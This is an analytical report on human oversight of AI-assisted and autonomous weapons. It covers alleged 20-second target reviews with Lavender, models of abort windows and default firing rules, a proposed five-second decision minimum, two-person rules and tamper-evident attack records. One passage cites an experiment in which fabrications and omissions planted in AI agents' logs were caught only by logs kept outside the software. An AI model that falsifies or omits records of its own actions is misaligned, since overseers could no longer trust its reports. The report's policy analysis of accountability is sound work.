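Most of the recent allegations of hurried approval concern decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources were six unnamed intelligence officers. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. According to the report, the army knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

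The Israeli army disputed this account. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack, and that it did not use AI to identify militants. It also said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. Both accounts of the reviews could be true if officers spent only seconds on the examinations that the rules required. Outsiders have no complete record of the reviews, so they can't tell how common the 20-second check was.

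If the allegation is true, the reviews were short because of decisions about staffing and pace, not because an incoming weapon left no time for longer ones. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take about 6,170 hours, which 20 analysts working eight hours a day could finish in 39 days.

Less is known about AI's role in the 2026 Iran war. Officials have confirmed that it helped analysts identify potential targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites press reports that Maven included Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, and that AI helped the military strike many more targets than people could have prepared alone. Its paper also says that there were documented targeting errors. In March, US senators asked Secretary Hegseth to explain the bombing of a school and other civilian casualties.

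No one has proved that the software contributed to that bombing or that anyone approved it hastily. An outdated database or a human analyst could produce the same mistake. To settle the question, investigators would need to know what the software recommended, what else the analysts saw and how long they spent on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation itself says the analysts' ability to assess AI recommendations is unclear.

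Evidence from such systems applies fairly directly to a weapon that waits for approval, because in both cases a person decides whether to accept a machine's proposal and could defer to it too readily. A headquarters usually has more time and more sources of information, which suggests that an operator with a single camera feed would do no better. The evidence is much less useful for judging a weapon that attacks without approval. It can't show how often the weapon would choose a wrong target, and poor human review doesn't mean that the machine is accurate without it. It also can't show how a crew would respond to an incoming missile, when refusing to fire would put them in immediate danger.

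### When the machine is the better judge

People make many mistakes that software doesn't cause. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* cites estimates that friendly fire causes up to 20 per cent of wartime casualties. The Vincennes crew would have done better to rely on their computer. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that future machines might follow the law of war better than soldiers, because they don't feel fear or anger and can hold fire without needing to protect themselves. Arkin acknowledged that engineers would first have to solve daunting problems in telling targets apart.

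Experiments on automation bias also contain evidence that decision aids help. *Automation*, a report from the same line of research as the simulator study, found that people responded correctly to 83.68 per cent of events without an aid and 88.67 per cent with one. The aid itself was right 88 per cent of the time, so people using it did almost exactly as well as the aid alone and caught few of its errors.

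A good human reviewer and a machine should do better together than either would alone, provided that they make different mistakes. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that image-recognition programs can make strange errors that a person would notice at once. In one test, researchers got a program to mistake a turtle for a rifle. Newer programs make fewer such errors, but they won't necessarily do better in every case. Human review is most useful when a person can recognise something the machine misses, such as a gesture of surrender, and least useful when both must rely on the same faint radar return.

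War on the Rocks questions the case for keeping a person in the loop where a weapon works better alone, and argues that an illusion of control can distract people from better safeguards. This argument is convincing for the defence of a ship, where a late approval can be as bad as none. It is less convincing for a planned strike on a building, where the attacker can usually wait and a wrong approval may kill a family.

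Hawley, who spent decades warning about Patriot's automatic mode, accepts its use when ballistic missiles arrive in salvos too large for operators to approve each interception. Hawley recommends that crews learn from experience when to trust the system, and expect the answer to change with the situation.

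## Abort windows and minimum decision times

When missiles arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot, people can still try to stop wrong shots. Supervised weapons depend on this, but a person often has less time to step in than it seems.

### The steps of an abort

First, someone or something has to notice the error. A person or a program then decides to stop the attack and sends a command, which has to reach the weapon in time for it to respond. An artillery shell can't respond at all, while a drone may need a second or two to turn away.

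Suppose a drone is flying towards a lorry at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres a second. A command takes 1 second to reach it and the turn takes 2 seconds, so the abort window closes 3 seconds before impact. If the operator needs 4 seconds to notice a problem and 3 to decide, they can't save a child who comes into view less than 10 seconds before impact, even if the link works and they make no mistake. The drone travels about 280 metres in those 10 seconds, and a missile flying at 300 metres a second would travel 3 km.

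The abort window opens when the problem becomes visible, which may be long after the attack began. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) measures the window for cyber weapons from the moment the attacker can observe an action to the moment the action becomes irreversible. By that measure, a months-long operation has no abort window if the first visible sign of a mistake is the damage itself.

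A weapon can also carry out every step of an abort by itself, as the Harpy does when it breaks off because its target radar has fallen silent. This kind of abort is fast and an enemy can't jam it, but it responds only to the condition its designers chose, so the Harpy would not break off because an ambulance was parked beside the radar. The enemy can also save the radar by switching it off, but the attacker still gets much of what they wanted because a silent radar can't guide missiles.

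The Harop, a related Israeli weapon, carries a camera and a data link, so its operator can call off a dive and send it back to circling. Recall suits loitering munitions because a cancelled attack doesn't waste the weapon, which can try again a few minutes later. The operator can respond to things no designer foresaw, but only while the link holds. A weapon could obey its operator while it has a link and follow a fixed rule for breaking off when it doesn't.

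### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I obliges attackers to call off an attack, or at least pause it, once it "becomes apparent" that they are not attacking a military objective, that the target has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

Sari explains that the drafters gave separate duties to those who launch an attack because the planners' observations might have been partly wrong, or circumstances might have changed profoundly since. Unlike the duty to verify, the duty to cancel can continue after the engagement begins, for as long as someone can stop the weapon.

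The duty to cancel an attack arises when a mistake "becomes apparent", but if an autonomous weapon sends nothing back, a mistake may never become apparent to anyone. A military could therefore reduce how often the duty arises by watching less. The duty to take feasible precautions partly prevents this. If the ICRC is right that attackers must, when feasible, choose a weapon that lets a person intervene, they can't avoid the duty to cancel by choosing a weapon that rules out intervention.

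It is also unclear whether an error is "apparent" when only the weapon has detected it. Suppose its camera picks up a red cross on a roof, but its software has no rule for red crosses. The commander could truthfully say that nobody knew. A lawyer might reply that whoever approved the weapon should have required it to abort when it detected one. That reply seems sound for well-known emblems, but is harder to apply to a school with no markings.

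### Fire unless stopped, or hold unless approved

Every weapon that a person can stop needs a rule for what it does when it receives no command. It can fire unless someone stops it, or hold fire unless someone approves. A simple model shows how much this choice matters.

Let *n* be the chance that the operator notices that an attack is wrong, *l* the chance that the link works, and *t* the chance that the answer arrives in time.

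If the weapon fires unless stopped, preventing a wrong attack requires all three things to go right, which has probability *n* × *l* × *t*. If the weapon holds unless approved, a wrong attack goes ahead only when the operator misses the error and the mistaken approval gets through in time. A valid attack also needs an approval that gets through.

- Wrong attacks that proceed, fire unless stopped: 1 − *nlt*
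- Wrong attacks that proceed, hold unless approved: (1 − *n*)*lt*
- Valid attacks lost, hold unless approved: 1 − *lt*

With *n* = 0.5, *l* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.9, 64 per cent of wrong attacks proceed under the first default and 36 per cent under the second, but the second also prevents 28 per cent of valid attacks.

The model assumes that the three chances are independent and the same under both defaults. It also assumes that the operator never mistakes a valid target for a wrong one and tries to approve every attack that seems valid, and that the weapon prompts the operator only once. Some of these assumptions would fail in practice. An operator who looks for longer is more likely to notice an error but less likely to answer in time, and jamming may blur the picture as well as block the reply.

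The gap between 64 and 36 is 28 percentage points, the same as the share of valid attacks lost. They match because subtracting the second formula from the first leaves 1 − *lt*, the chance that no answer arrives in time. The two defaults differ only when that happens, and holding fire then blocks valid and wrong attacks alike. It therefore makes the weapon more cautious but no better at telling them apart.

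Which default is better therefore depends on how often the weapon is wrong and how much harm each kind of failure would do. Suppose it proposes 100 attacks and 10 are wrong. On average, holding unless approved prevents 2.8 more wrong attacks than firing unless stopped, but loses 25.2 more valid ones. Holding is better only if a wrong attack does more than nine times as much harm as a lost valid attack. Losing a strike on a parked vehicle may do little harm, since the attacker can usually try again, but a ship that fails to intercept a missile may sink.

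| Situation | *n* | *l* | *t* | Wrong attacks that proceed: fire unless stopped | Wrong attacks that proceed: hold unless approved | Valid attacks lost by holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 64% | 36% | 28% |
| Heavy jamming | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 91% | 9% | 82% |
| Very little time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 88% | 12% | 76% |
| Better-informed operator | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 42% | 14% | 28% |
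| Perfect link and ample time | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The choice of default matters most when the link is poor or time is short. With a perfect link and ample time, the default makes no difference, and only a better-informed operator can reduce the number of wrong attacks.

A loitering weapon could repeat its request for approval if it received no reply. Using the starting figures, and assuming that the link and timing on the second request are independent of the first, the share of valid attacks lost would fall from 28 to about 8 per cent. But the share of wrong attacks that proceed would rise from 36 to 46 per cent, because more of the operator's mistaken approvals would get through.

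Multiplying the chances also means that strength at one step can't make up for failure at another. Nayak and colleagues instead take a weighted average of five scores, giving the ability to override a weapon a weight of 30 per cent and the time available 10 per cent. A weapon with a zero for time and perfect scores for the other four would get 0.90. It would pass their threshold of 0.875 for a target that is 85 per cent likely to be civilian, even though nobody could stop it in time. They recognise that a high total can hide a weak score, and require a separate check of each one.

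### The drone that didn't wait

Lena Trabucco's scenario for West Point's Modern War Institute shows how easily people can mistake one default for the other. An AI-enabled Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area and predicts that it will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The drone prompts its operators to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone fires without having received approval or refusal, and six noncombatants die.

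A request for authorisation suggests that the weapon will wait for an answer. This weapon would proceed if the operator didn't answer, so the operator had to refuse before a deadline to stop it. To an operator who didn't know that, deliberating would have seemed cautious, when the only safe course was to refuse at once and think afterwards.

The deadline had a humanitarian purpose, since the strike was meant to happen before the vehicle reached people's homes. But the operator's doubt should have counted against firing. If the drone had held fire, its side would have lost a chance to hit one vehicle, which it might have found again later.

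Trabucco wants people to examine earlier choices, including the decision to let the drone strike by itself in remote areas. Trabucco also argues that requiring approval gives up the main advantage of autonomy. Requiring approval does give up speed, but autonomy gained very little here because the drone had already waited about fourteen seconds for an answer. Someone could have decided long before the flight what the drone should do if no answer came.

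### The five-second proposal

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a five-second rule, called "Human in the Loop Delay Minima", that would cover lethal decisions about people and about platforms such as vehicles and ships.

ARI would exempt active protection systems such as Trophy and Iron Fist, and systems that shoot down artillery and mortar rounds. If commanders waived the rule for other missions, the military would have to notify Congress, as it already does for some cyber operations. ARI wants the burden of justification to fall on whoever removes the person.

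The second part of the proposal would require an AI system to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. The supplier would also provide a "model card", a standard document listing the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which the system has passed tests, its known failures and the uses for which it is not certified. The card would make a minimum decision time more useful, because an operator can use five seconds better if they already know the software's weaknesses, such as poor performance in snow.

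The time rule needs tighter wording in at least two places. One is what happens when the operator doesn't respond. ARI's report describes the rule as making semi-autonomous operation the default, by which it means that the weapon stops and waits for approval. But ARI's separate defence of the five-second figure requires only that five seconds "elapse" between the machine's recommendation and the attack. Trabucco's drone would have met that condition with about nine seconds to spare. A law would have to state that no response counts as a refusal.

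A law setting a minimum decision time would also have to deal with several proposals at once. If the minimum is five seconds and ten targets appear together, the requirement is met for all ten after five seconds, even though the operator has had an average of half a second for each. The law could instead guarantee a minimum amount of one person's attention per target. That would be much harder to check, but it is closer to what ARI wants.

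### Where three and seven seconds come from

ARI says that people can't build even a minimal awareness of a situation in less than about three seconds, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Five seconds is in the middle. The source for both figures is a laboratory study of driving, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*

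The researchers wanted to know how quickly someone in a self-driving car could understand the traffic before taking over. They showed 34 people, aged 20 to 31 and recruited at an engineering university, 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway with four or six other cars. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each one, participants placed the cars on an overhead view, with no time limit, and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. Two groups of 17 saw clips that ended the same way but started at different points, so the researchers could compare short and long looks at the same traffic.

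| What participants had to reproduce | When the gains levelled off |
|---|---|
| The number of cars | About 7 seconds |
| Their positions | About 12 seconds |
| Their relative speeds | Not by 20 seconds |

ARI's seven-second figure therefore applies to counting cars. Lu and colleagues found that participants did better on several measures after three seconds than after one, but they did not identify three seconds as a minimum for awareness. They also mention an earlier pilot in which seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over. The shortest time was three seconds, and twelve seconds was generally enough.

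No clip lasted five seconds, and the results do not show a steep improvement around that length. On average, participants judged numbers, positions and speeds only slightly better after seven seconds than after three, though they improved more on a measure of the overall layout. Clips of different lengths also showed different traffic, so these comparisons are noisy. Although the study is good evidence that a longer look helps, it only weakly supports any particular time between three and seven seconds.

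The study could not recommend one lead time for all situations, because the time needed depends so much on how complex the traffic is. It also warned that its results might underestimate the time real drivers need. Participants knew what the task was, had nothing to distract them, and saw cars that never changed lane or speed.

Other driving research gives some support to five seconds. Lu and colleagues cite a simulator experiment in which few drivers with two seconds' warning got through a hazard safely, while those with five or eight seconds did considerably better. But *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* found that drivers need longer when the hazard is hidden and has to be anticipated. It compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds, and drivers taking over control needed at least eight seconds to detect the hazard as well as those who had been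 in control all along.

A follow-up, *Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020), tested decisions as well as memory. In it, 32 people watched clips in which a car had sometimes stopped directly ahead, then chose whether to steer left, steer right, only brake or do nothing. When there was a hazard, people who had watched for three to nine seconds chose correctly about 75 to 80 per cent of the time, and a longer clip helped little. The researchers think this was because the cars blocking an escape route became relevant only at the end. Among those who correctly steered right, 31 per cent later failed to place any car close by in the left lane. People can make a good choice with a poor picture of the whole scene, so choosing well and building a full picture may take different amounts of time.

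At the end of the one-second clips, only 10 per cent of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror if there was a hazard ahead, compared with 48 per cent if there wasn't. The researchers compare this to witnesses who stare at a robber's gun and miss everything else. An operator with a very short window might look only at the suspected launcher and miss the people walking towards it.

In this experiment, participants chose only after the clip had ended, and took about two seconds on average. ARI's five seconds would have to cover looking, deciding and responding. If an operator also needed two seconds to decide and respond, three would be left for looking, which is ARI's minimum.

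### Whether driving is a fair comparison

ARI calls driving a close civilian parallel and says it relies on driving studies because research on weapons is limited. The two tasks are similar because drivers and weapon operators may both have to make sense of a moving scene after a machine has been in charge. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* applies the same findings to people who supervise vehicles from a distance, whose job is closer to a drone operator's. It concludes that people perceive their surroundings quickly but take longer to understand what others are doing.

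Operators usually need that slower kind of understanding in an attack. A driver only has to see a van to know it is an obstacle, but an operator judging whether it is a lawful target may need to know who is using it, where it is heading and who is nearby. The drivers in these experiments also had no enemy trying to deceive them and no computer recommending an answer, so the results can't show how long someone needs to overcome automation bias.

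The experiment may also overstate the time operators need, because participants began each clip knowing nothing about the scene. A drone crew that has followed one vehicle for an hour may need only a moment to confirm that nothing has changed, yet a fixed minimum applies equally to that crew and to someone who has just sat down. A better experiment would test trained operators on realistic targets, make some of the proposals wrong and vary the time allowed. It would measure how *n* and *t* change together, which anyone choosing a minimum needs to know.

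ARI takes its upper limit from research on combat identification, in which position updates that arrived about ten seconds late made it harder to tell friend from foe. That finding concerns outdated information. It isn't evidence about what an operator loses by waiting, because an operator who pauses over a live picture receives new information throughout the pause.

### Windows of ten seconds or less

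ARI's report also says that in engagements lasting ten seconds or less, the distinction between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless, because the operator can't take in a recommendation and override it in time. This seems to undermine the report's own proposal. If the claim is right, a law guaranteeing five seconds might not give anyone enough time to exercise control.

The ten-second figure covers the whole engagement, from detection to impact, including time the equipment uses, while the five-second figure covers only the decision. Five seconds protected for a decision in a longer engagement could therefore be better than the time left for one in a ten-second engagement. ARI also concedes that five seconds would not by itself have solved the problem in its main example, in which a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado in 2003. It presents the minimum as a first condition that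 training and better displays can build on.

But that example is doubtful, because the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute. Without the example, ARI has little evidence that control disappears at ten seconds.

The claim is also wrong if taken literally, because short windows make the two modes more different. If an operator can never answer in time, every wrong attack proceeds under "fire unless stopped" and none does under "hold unless approved". The modes also differ when an operator approves everything but some approvals fail to arrive. With *n* = 0 and the earlier figures for the link and timing, 100 per cent of wrong attacks proceed under "fire unless stopped" and 72 per cent under "hold unless approved". ARI's stronger point is that the person adds nothing in these cases. Only a lost link or a missed deadline then stops wrong attacks, and it stops valid ones just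 as often.

### The response in Congress

Members of Congress considered human control of weapons in 2026. The main bills regulate who is responsible and when a weapon must stop, but they do not set an abort window or a minimum decision time in seconds.

In June, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. Its design rules contain no minimum decision time. They would require a weapon to stop an engagement that it can't complete within its set time, area and targets until its operator and commander have reassessed the situation. Operators would need clear procedures for shutting down every function. If an unmanned weapon lost its link, it could not select and attack anything that an authorised operator had not already selected. Holding fire would therefore be the default after a lost link, which is when the choice matters most in the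 model.

In July, Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a bipartisan House bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. It would require the Pentagon to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating each use of force. Intentionally lethal uses would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", a supervisor who can only stop an attack might satisfy this requirement. The bill would exempt defences against missiles and other incoming weapons.

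For the first five years, commanders or operators would also have to check each target against information that doesn't come exclusively from AI. That could take much longer than five seconds, but it would give them information on which to base a decision. The bill also calls for a report on how far its rules have "prevented or delayed" the use of force. It could provide badly needed evidence on the drawbacks of delay, but would be more useful if it also had to include a count of the mistaken attacks that the delay prevented.

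Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) identified the annual defence policy bill as the most likely route for any such limits. ARI's president, Brad Carson, and two other advocates had already urged the armed services committees to use the bill to keep humans in control of lethal decisions (Carson, Steinhauser and Beall, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). The Senate committee's draft would bar the use of AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). That language resembles existing Pentagon policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the House version as sparer and final passage as uncertain.

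### Objections to a fixed minimum

People can die because of a delay. A machine gun firing 600 rounds a minute fires 50 in five seconds, and ARI's exemptions mainly cover defences against munitions already in flight, not attacks on the gunner. Waiting can also endanger civilians, since a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h covers 83 metres in five seconds and may reach a crowded street.

ARI's answer is the waiver, but a commander would have to issue it before the shooting starts. If commanders waive the rule for a whole campaign to be safe, it will have little effect, and notifying Congress won't restore the lost seconds. A waiver limited to one mission and a short period would be a better compromise. The objection is weak for a strike that staff have planned for hours, because five more seconds will rarely change the result.

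Enemies may also ignore the rule and gain an advantage, as ARI concedes. ARI replies that even Aegis and Patriot leave their supervisors a few seconds to intervene, but it puts those windows in the "low single-digit seconds", which may be less than the rule's five. A better reply is that the rule would exempt the defences most exposed to a faster enemy. The disadvantage would be greater in a duel between armed drones, where a side that waits five seconds may lose its drone. But a legislature could reasonably exempt that fight too if neither drone has anyone aboard.

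The hardest objection to answer is that an operator can wait five seconds and press the button without having thought or learned anything. ARI accepts this and calls time necessary but not sufficient, which is a fair defence of having some minimum but not of choosing five seconds. A legal minimum may also become the normal allowance if designers treat it as proof that a review is adequate. ARI says the military services could always require more time, but they can do that without a law, and commanders who want to move faster would pressure them not to.

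A Small Wars Journal article questions whether the last few seconds deserve so much attention. Its example is a commander who lets a weapon operate for one hour against enemy armoured vehicles, within fixed boundaries, with confidence thresholds, abort procedures and a record of every action. Human judgement has already shaped that attack, and having another person click "approve" might add little. This argument is persuasive in an empty desert, but an abort procedure written before launch works only if someone can see the error and the command can still reach the weapon. A commander who relies on such a procedure needs to know how often it would succeed and what the weapon will do when it fails.

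## Second persons, observers and records of the decision

If one person approves an attack alone, a mistake may go unnoticed, and that person's account may later be the only evidence of how they decided. A witness requirement can mean that someone watches the target at the time of the attack, that a second person must agree to the attack, or that a record lets others confirm later who decided on it.

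The phrase isn't an established legal term, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't use it. Militaries have used observers and second persons under other names for decades, mostly with weapons that people aim themselves. Records that would let outsiders check individual attacks are still largely a proposal.

### Controllers who watch the target

In close air support, aircraft attack an enemy near friendly troops, and a controller, usually on the ground with those troops, directs the pilots. According to *Aviation Employment Considerations*, a U.S. Marine Corps handout for student officers, the controller first tells the pilots what type of control will apply and whether they must find the target themselves or may bomb a set of coordinates.

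The controller then reads out a standard nine-line brief, which includes a description of the target, its location and elevation, and the position of friendly troops. The pilots read the critical items back so that the controller can correct any error. If everything matches, the controller clears the attack with the words "cleared hot". Anyone taking part can still stop it by calling "abort" three times over the radio, according to the military aviation site Fighter Sweep. Some weapons can respond to an abort call even after launch, and a revision of *Joint Publication 3-09.3*, the US armed forces' joint doctrine on close air support, added guidance on these late aborts.

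The three types of control differ in what the controller has to see.

| Type | What the controller must see | What the clearance covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target and the attacking aircraft | One attack |
| 2 | The target, directly, electronically or through another observer, but not necessarily the aircraft | One attack |
| 3 | Neither | Several attacks within set restrictions |

In Type 1, the controller also uses the direction of the aircraft's nose to judge where the weapon will land. Commanders may choose Type 1 when they lack confidence in the aircraft, when troops are already fighting at close range, or when the pilots speak another language. A lack of confidence in a new autonomous weapon would be a good reason to watch it just as closely. Type 2 suits night attacks, bad weather and weapons launched from far away.

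Under Type 3, the controller sets restrictions, gives a blanket clearance ("cleared to engage") and follows the attacks by radio, with authority to abort them. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon within fixed limits does something similar. But a pilot under Type 3 control still decides when to attack and can usually look at the target first, so the pilot does much of the observing that the controller is no longer required to do. An autonomous weapon has no pilot to do this. However, the handout allows attacks on coordinates under any type of control, and the crew doesn't have to see the target in these attacks. Under Type 3, this means that nobody may be observing the target when the weapon leaves the aircraft.

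A read-back only confirms that both people have the same information. If the controller has misread a map, the pilot's read-back will match the wrong coordinates. The procedure also exists largely to protect friendly troops, and the U.S. Marine Corps allows Type 3 control when the risk of hitting them is low. An observer for an autonomous weapon would also have to look out for civilians, who don't report their positions by radio.

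If the brief, the read-back and the clearance took 40 seconds in total, an aircraft circling overhead could easily wait, but a small drone starting its last kilometre would reach its target before the controller had finished.

### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The best-known rule requiring a second person applies to nuclear weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) gives the rule's purpose as ensuring that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Units identify "no-lone zones" around the weapons, where at least two authorised people must be present during any task.

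Both members of a two-person team must hold a certificate of personal reliability, have completed safety training, know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect a wrong step promptly. They also have a duty to stop any wrong step. Two people with only interim certificates can't form a team, and the guard who controls entry to a zone can't count as the second person for someone inside it. A violation occurs as soon as one person alone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they touch nothing.

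The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) applies the same general rule across the armed services. The manual permits some departures from safety rules in an emergency, but never the use of a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order. Distance helps to enforce the rule in missile silos, where, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, a launch requires two keys that are too far apart for one person to turn within the short time allowed.

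These measures guard against a rogue or careless individual, but they don't test whether an attack is lawful. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, and launch officers check that the order is genuine, not whether its targets are legitimate.

A second person for an autonomous weapon would have a harder job. The Air Force can define incorrect steps in advance because the task has a fixed procedure, but nobody can write equally complete rules for telling whether a lorry is carrying soldiers or refugees.

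### Two people watching the same screen

A second person helps most if they have information the first person lacks. In a flight-simulator experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students followed a faulty computer. The same researchers also compared two-person crews with people working alone, and found that the crews were just as likely to miss events the computer had missed and to follow its wrong prompts.

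For example, suppose software proposes 100 wrong targets, each operator alone would recognise 50 of them as wrong, and both must agree before an attack.

| Who reviews the targets | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|
| One operator | 50 |
| Two operators with independent information | 25 |
| Two operators with one screen that hides the error in 30 cases | About 36 |

In the last row, neither operator can recognise the 30 hidden errors. Each recognises 50 of the other 70, and together they miss only about 6 of those. A third or fourth person at the same screen could catch most of those 6 but none of the 30 hidden errors.

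Requiring two operators to agree also makes it less likely that an answer arrives in time. If each has a 90 per cent chance of answering before the deadline, independently of the other, both will do so 81 per cent of the time. In a very short engagement where each has a 30 per cent chance, both will answer in time only 9 per cent of the time, so a weapon that needs both approvals to fire will rarely fire in such engagements.

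Letting either person stop the attack avoids this problem. The abort call in close air support works this way. Suppose again that each observer recognises half of the errors and has a 30 per cent chance of acting in time, and that the link works. One observer would stop 15 per cent of wrong attacks, and two with independent information would stop about 28 per cent. The second observer adds no delay, but two people may call off more valid attacks by mistake.

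Software could make agreement much faster. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each designated officer a separately run software gate. A weapon could use force against certain kinds of target only if all the required gates approved, so one hacked component could not authorise an attack by itself. But the gates are fast only because they apply rules that people approved earlier, and no officer has to look at the target. Blycha and colleagues leave the use of their system in lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

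Digital approval by two officers also depends on whoever manages their keys. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, acknowledges that whoever controls the list of trusted keys decides which person each key represents. A dishonest administrator could defeat the two-person rule by registering two keys for one officer, without breaking the cryptography.

### Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records

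A record adds almost no delay, because people examine it after the attack. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Gubrud and Altmann proposed such records for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones.

Gubrud and Altmann want investigators to be able to check, after a particular attack, that a person decided on it. They don't try to prove that a weapon is incapable of attacking by itself, because a change of software setting might give it that ability. Governments would consider an inspection of the software far too intrusive, and they could install a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

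The scheme works as follows:

1. Equipment at the control station records the video and other data that the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the accountable operator and commander. Physical keys could hold these codes, and the weapon would not work without them.
2. A program takes the part of the record around the decision and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
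3. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores the hash with the time of the command to attack.
4. Another glass box on the weapon detects the shot or launch, then stores its time and a hash of the weapon's own data. Immediately after the attack, the control station sends its hash and time stamp to this box as well.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes from both boxes at intervals. The state keeps the actual records.
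6. If the organisation later asks about an attack, the state produces the record and inspectors calculate the hash again. A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the attack.

The time stamps must show that the command came before the shot. The control station's hash in the weapon's box also shows that the station and the weapon were in contact.

In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) proposes delaying disclosure until the information no longer affects the fighting, perhaps for months but not much longer than a year. The organisation could choose attacks to investigate at random or because they looked suspicious. An attack would be suspicious if, for example, it involved a reaction too fast for a person, or a swarm that split into more groups than a plausible number of operators could control.

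If the recording started when the target first appeared, it would also show how long the operator had looked at it. Investigators could then tell a considered decision from an approval given half a second after the target appeared. Comparable records from Gaza could show how common the alleged 20-second reviews were.

Gubrud and Altmann would exempt defences against missiles and shells when people can't react in time, but would still require supervision. If a person could respond, the system should wait as long as is safe before firing automatically. A ship's crew might have a minute to respond, while an armoured vehicle's defences would have to fire at once against a grenade launched from nearby. This rule adapts to the situation better than a fixed minimum of five seconds, but a defence that waits until the last moment may not have time to fire again if it misses.

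### Jammed, forged and missing records

The scheme works least well under jamming, which is also the condition that makes autonomy most attractive. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack can't return its glass box, so Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station just before the strike. A drone that lost its link in the last kilometre could not send that data. Investigators might have a record of the pilot locking onto a target, but not of whether the drone hit the same one. Altmann says that researchers still need to work out rules for such weapons and study how states might cheat.

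A matching hash proves that nobody has changed a record, but the record may have been false from the start. *A-Tag* (2026) points out that malware or an automated program can produce a valid digital signature with no person present. It proposes a device that signs a file only after detecting a live human. But the device is designed not to identify that person, and an operator may still press the button at every prompt.

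It may be easier to leave an attack out of a log than to forge a record of it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in logs of AI software's actions. Checks on the software's own log caught none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28. *Hearsay* (2026) accordingly does not count a log as tamper-evident if only the system that wrote it has signed it.

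Gubrud and Altmann's treaty organisation would provide an outside copy of the hashes, which prevents later changes. But the same state owns both glass boxes, and a drone it never registered would produce no hash. Inspectors would need another way to know that an attack had taken place.

Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for signs that a weapon attacked by itself, such as reactions faster than a person's or large swarms that adapt to events. Investigators could also examine wreckage. If a drone had no way to receive commands, it probably attacked by itself, and Kallenborn thinks the absence of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone could not have done so. That seems too strong, because the Harpy, which finds radars by itself, was built long before such chips were common. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves,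 so this evidence can supplement sealed records but not replace them.

### Secrecy and enforcement

The organisation's database stores hashes with time stamps, which could show when and how often a state's weapons fired. Gubrud and Altmann are therefore a little optimistic when they say that someone who stole the database would find only "strings of gibberish". The recordings are more sensitive. A state's tactics may have changed by the time it hands them over, but the video could still reveal the quality of a sensor that will stay in service for decades.

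Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already routinely record remote attacks. The main obstacle is a lack of political will. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) analysed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the regulated weapons had no oversight. States do respect some rules that nobody verifies, such as the bans on blinding lasers and expanding bullets (Gubrud and Altmann). But those weapons give an army little advantage in battle, and the temptation to cheat with autonomous weapons could be much greater.

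Current policies require much less than sealed records. Australia's defence policy of March 2026, as Blycha and colleagues describe it, requires an identifiable officer to be accountable for each function that uses AI. Officers must document any delegation or transfer of that accountability, and the link between an AI system's inputs and outputs must be traceable. These rules would help an investigator find the accountable officer, but they don't give outsiders a way to check a particular attack. In the United States, a record made at the time of the attack would make it easier to enforce the House bill's duty to identify who is responsible for each use of force.

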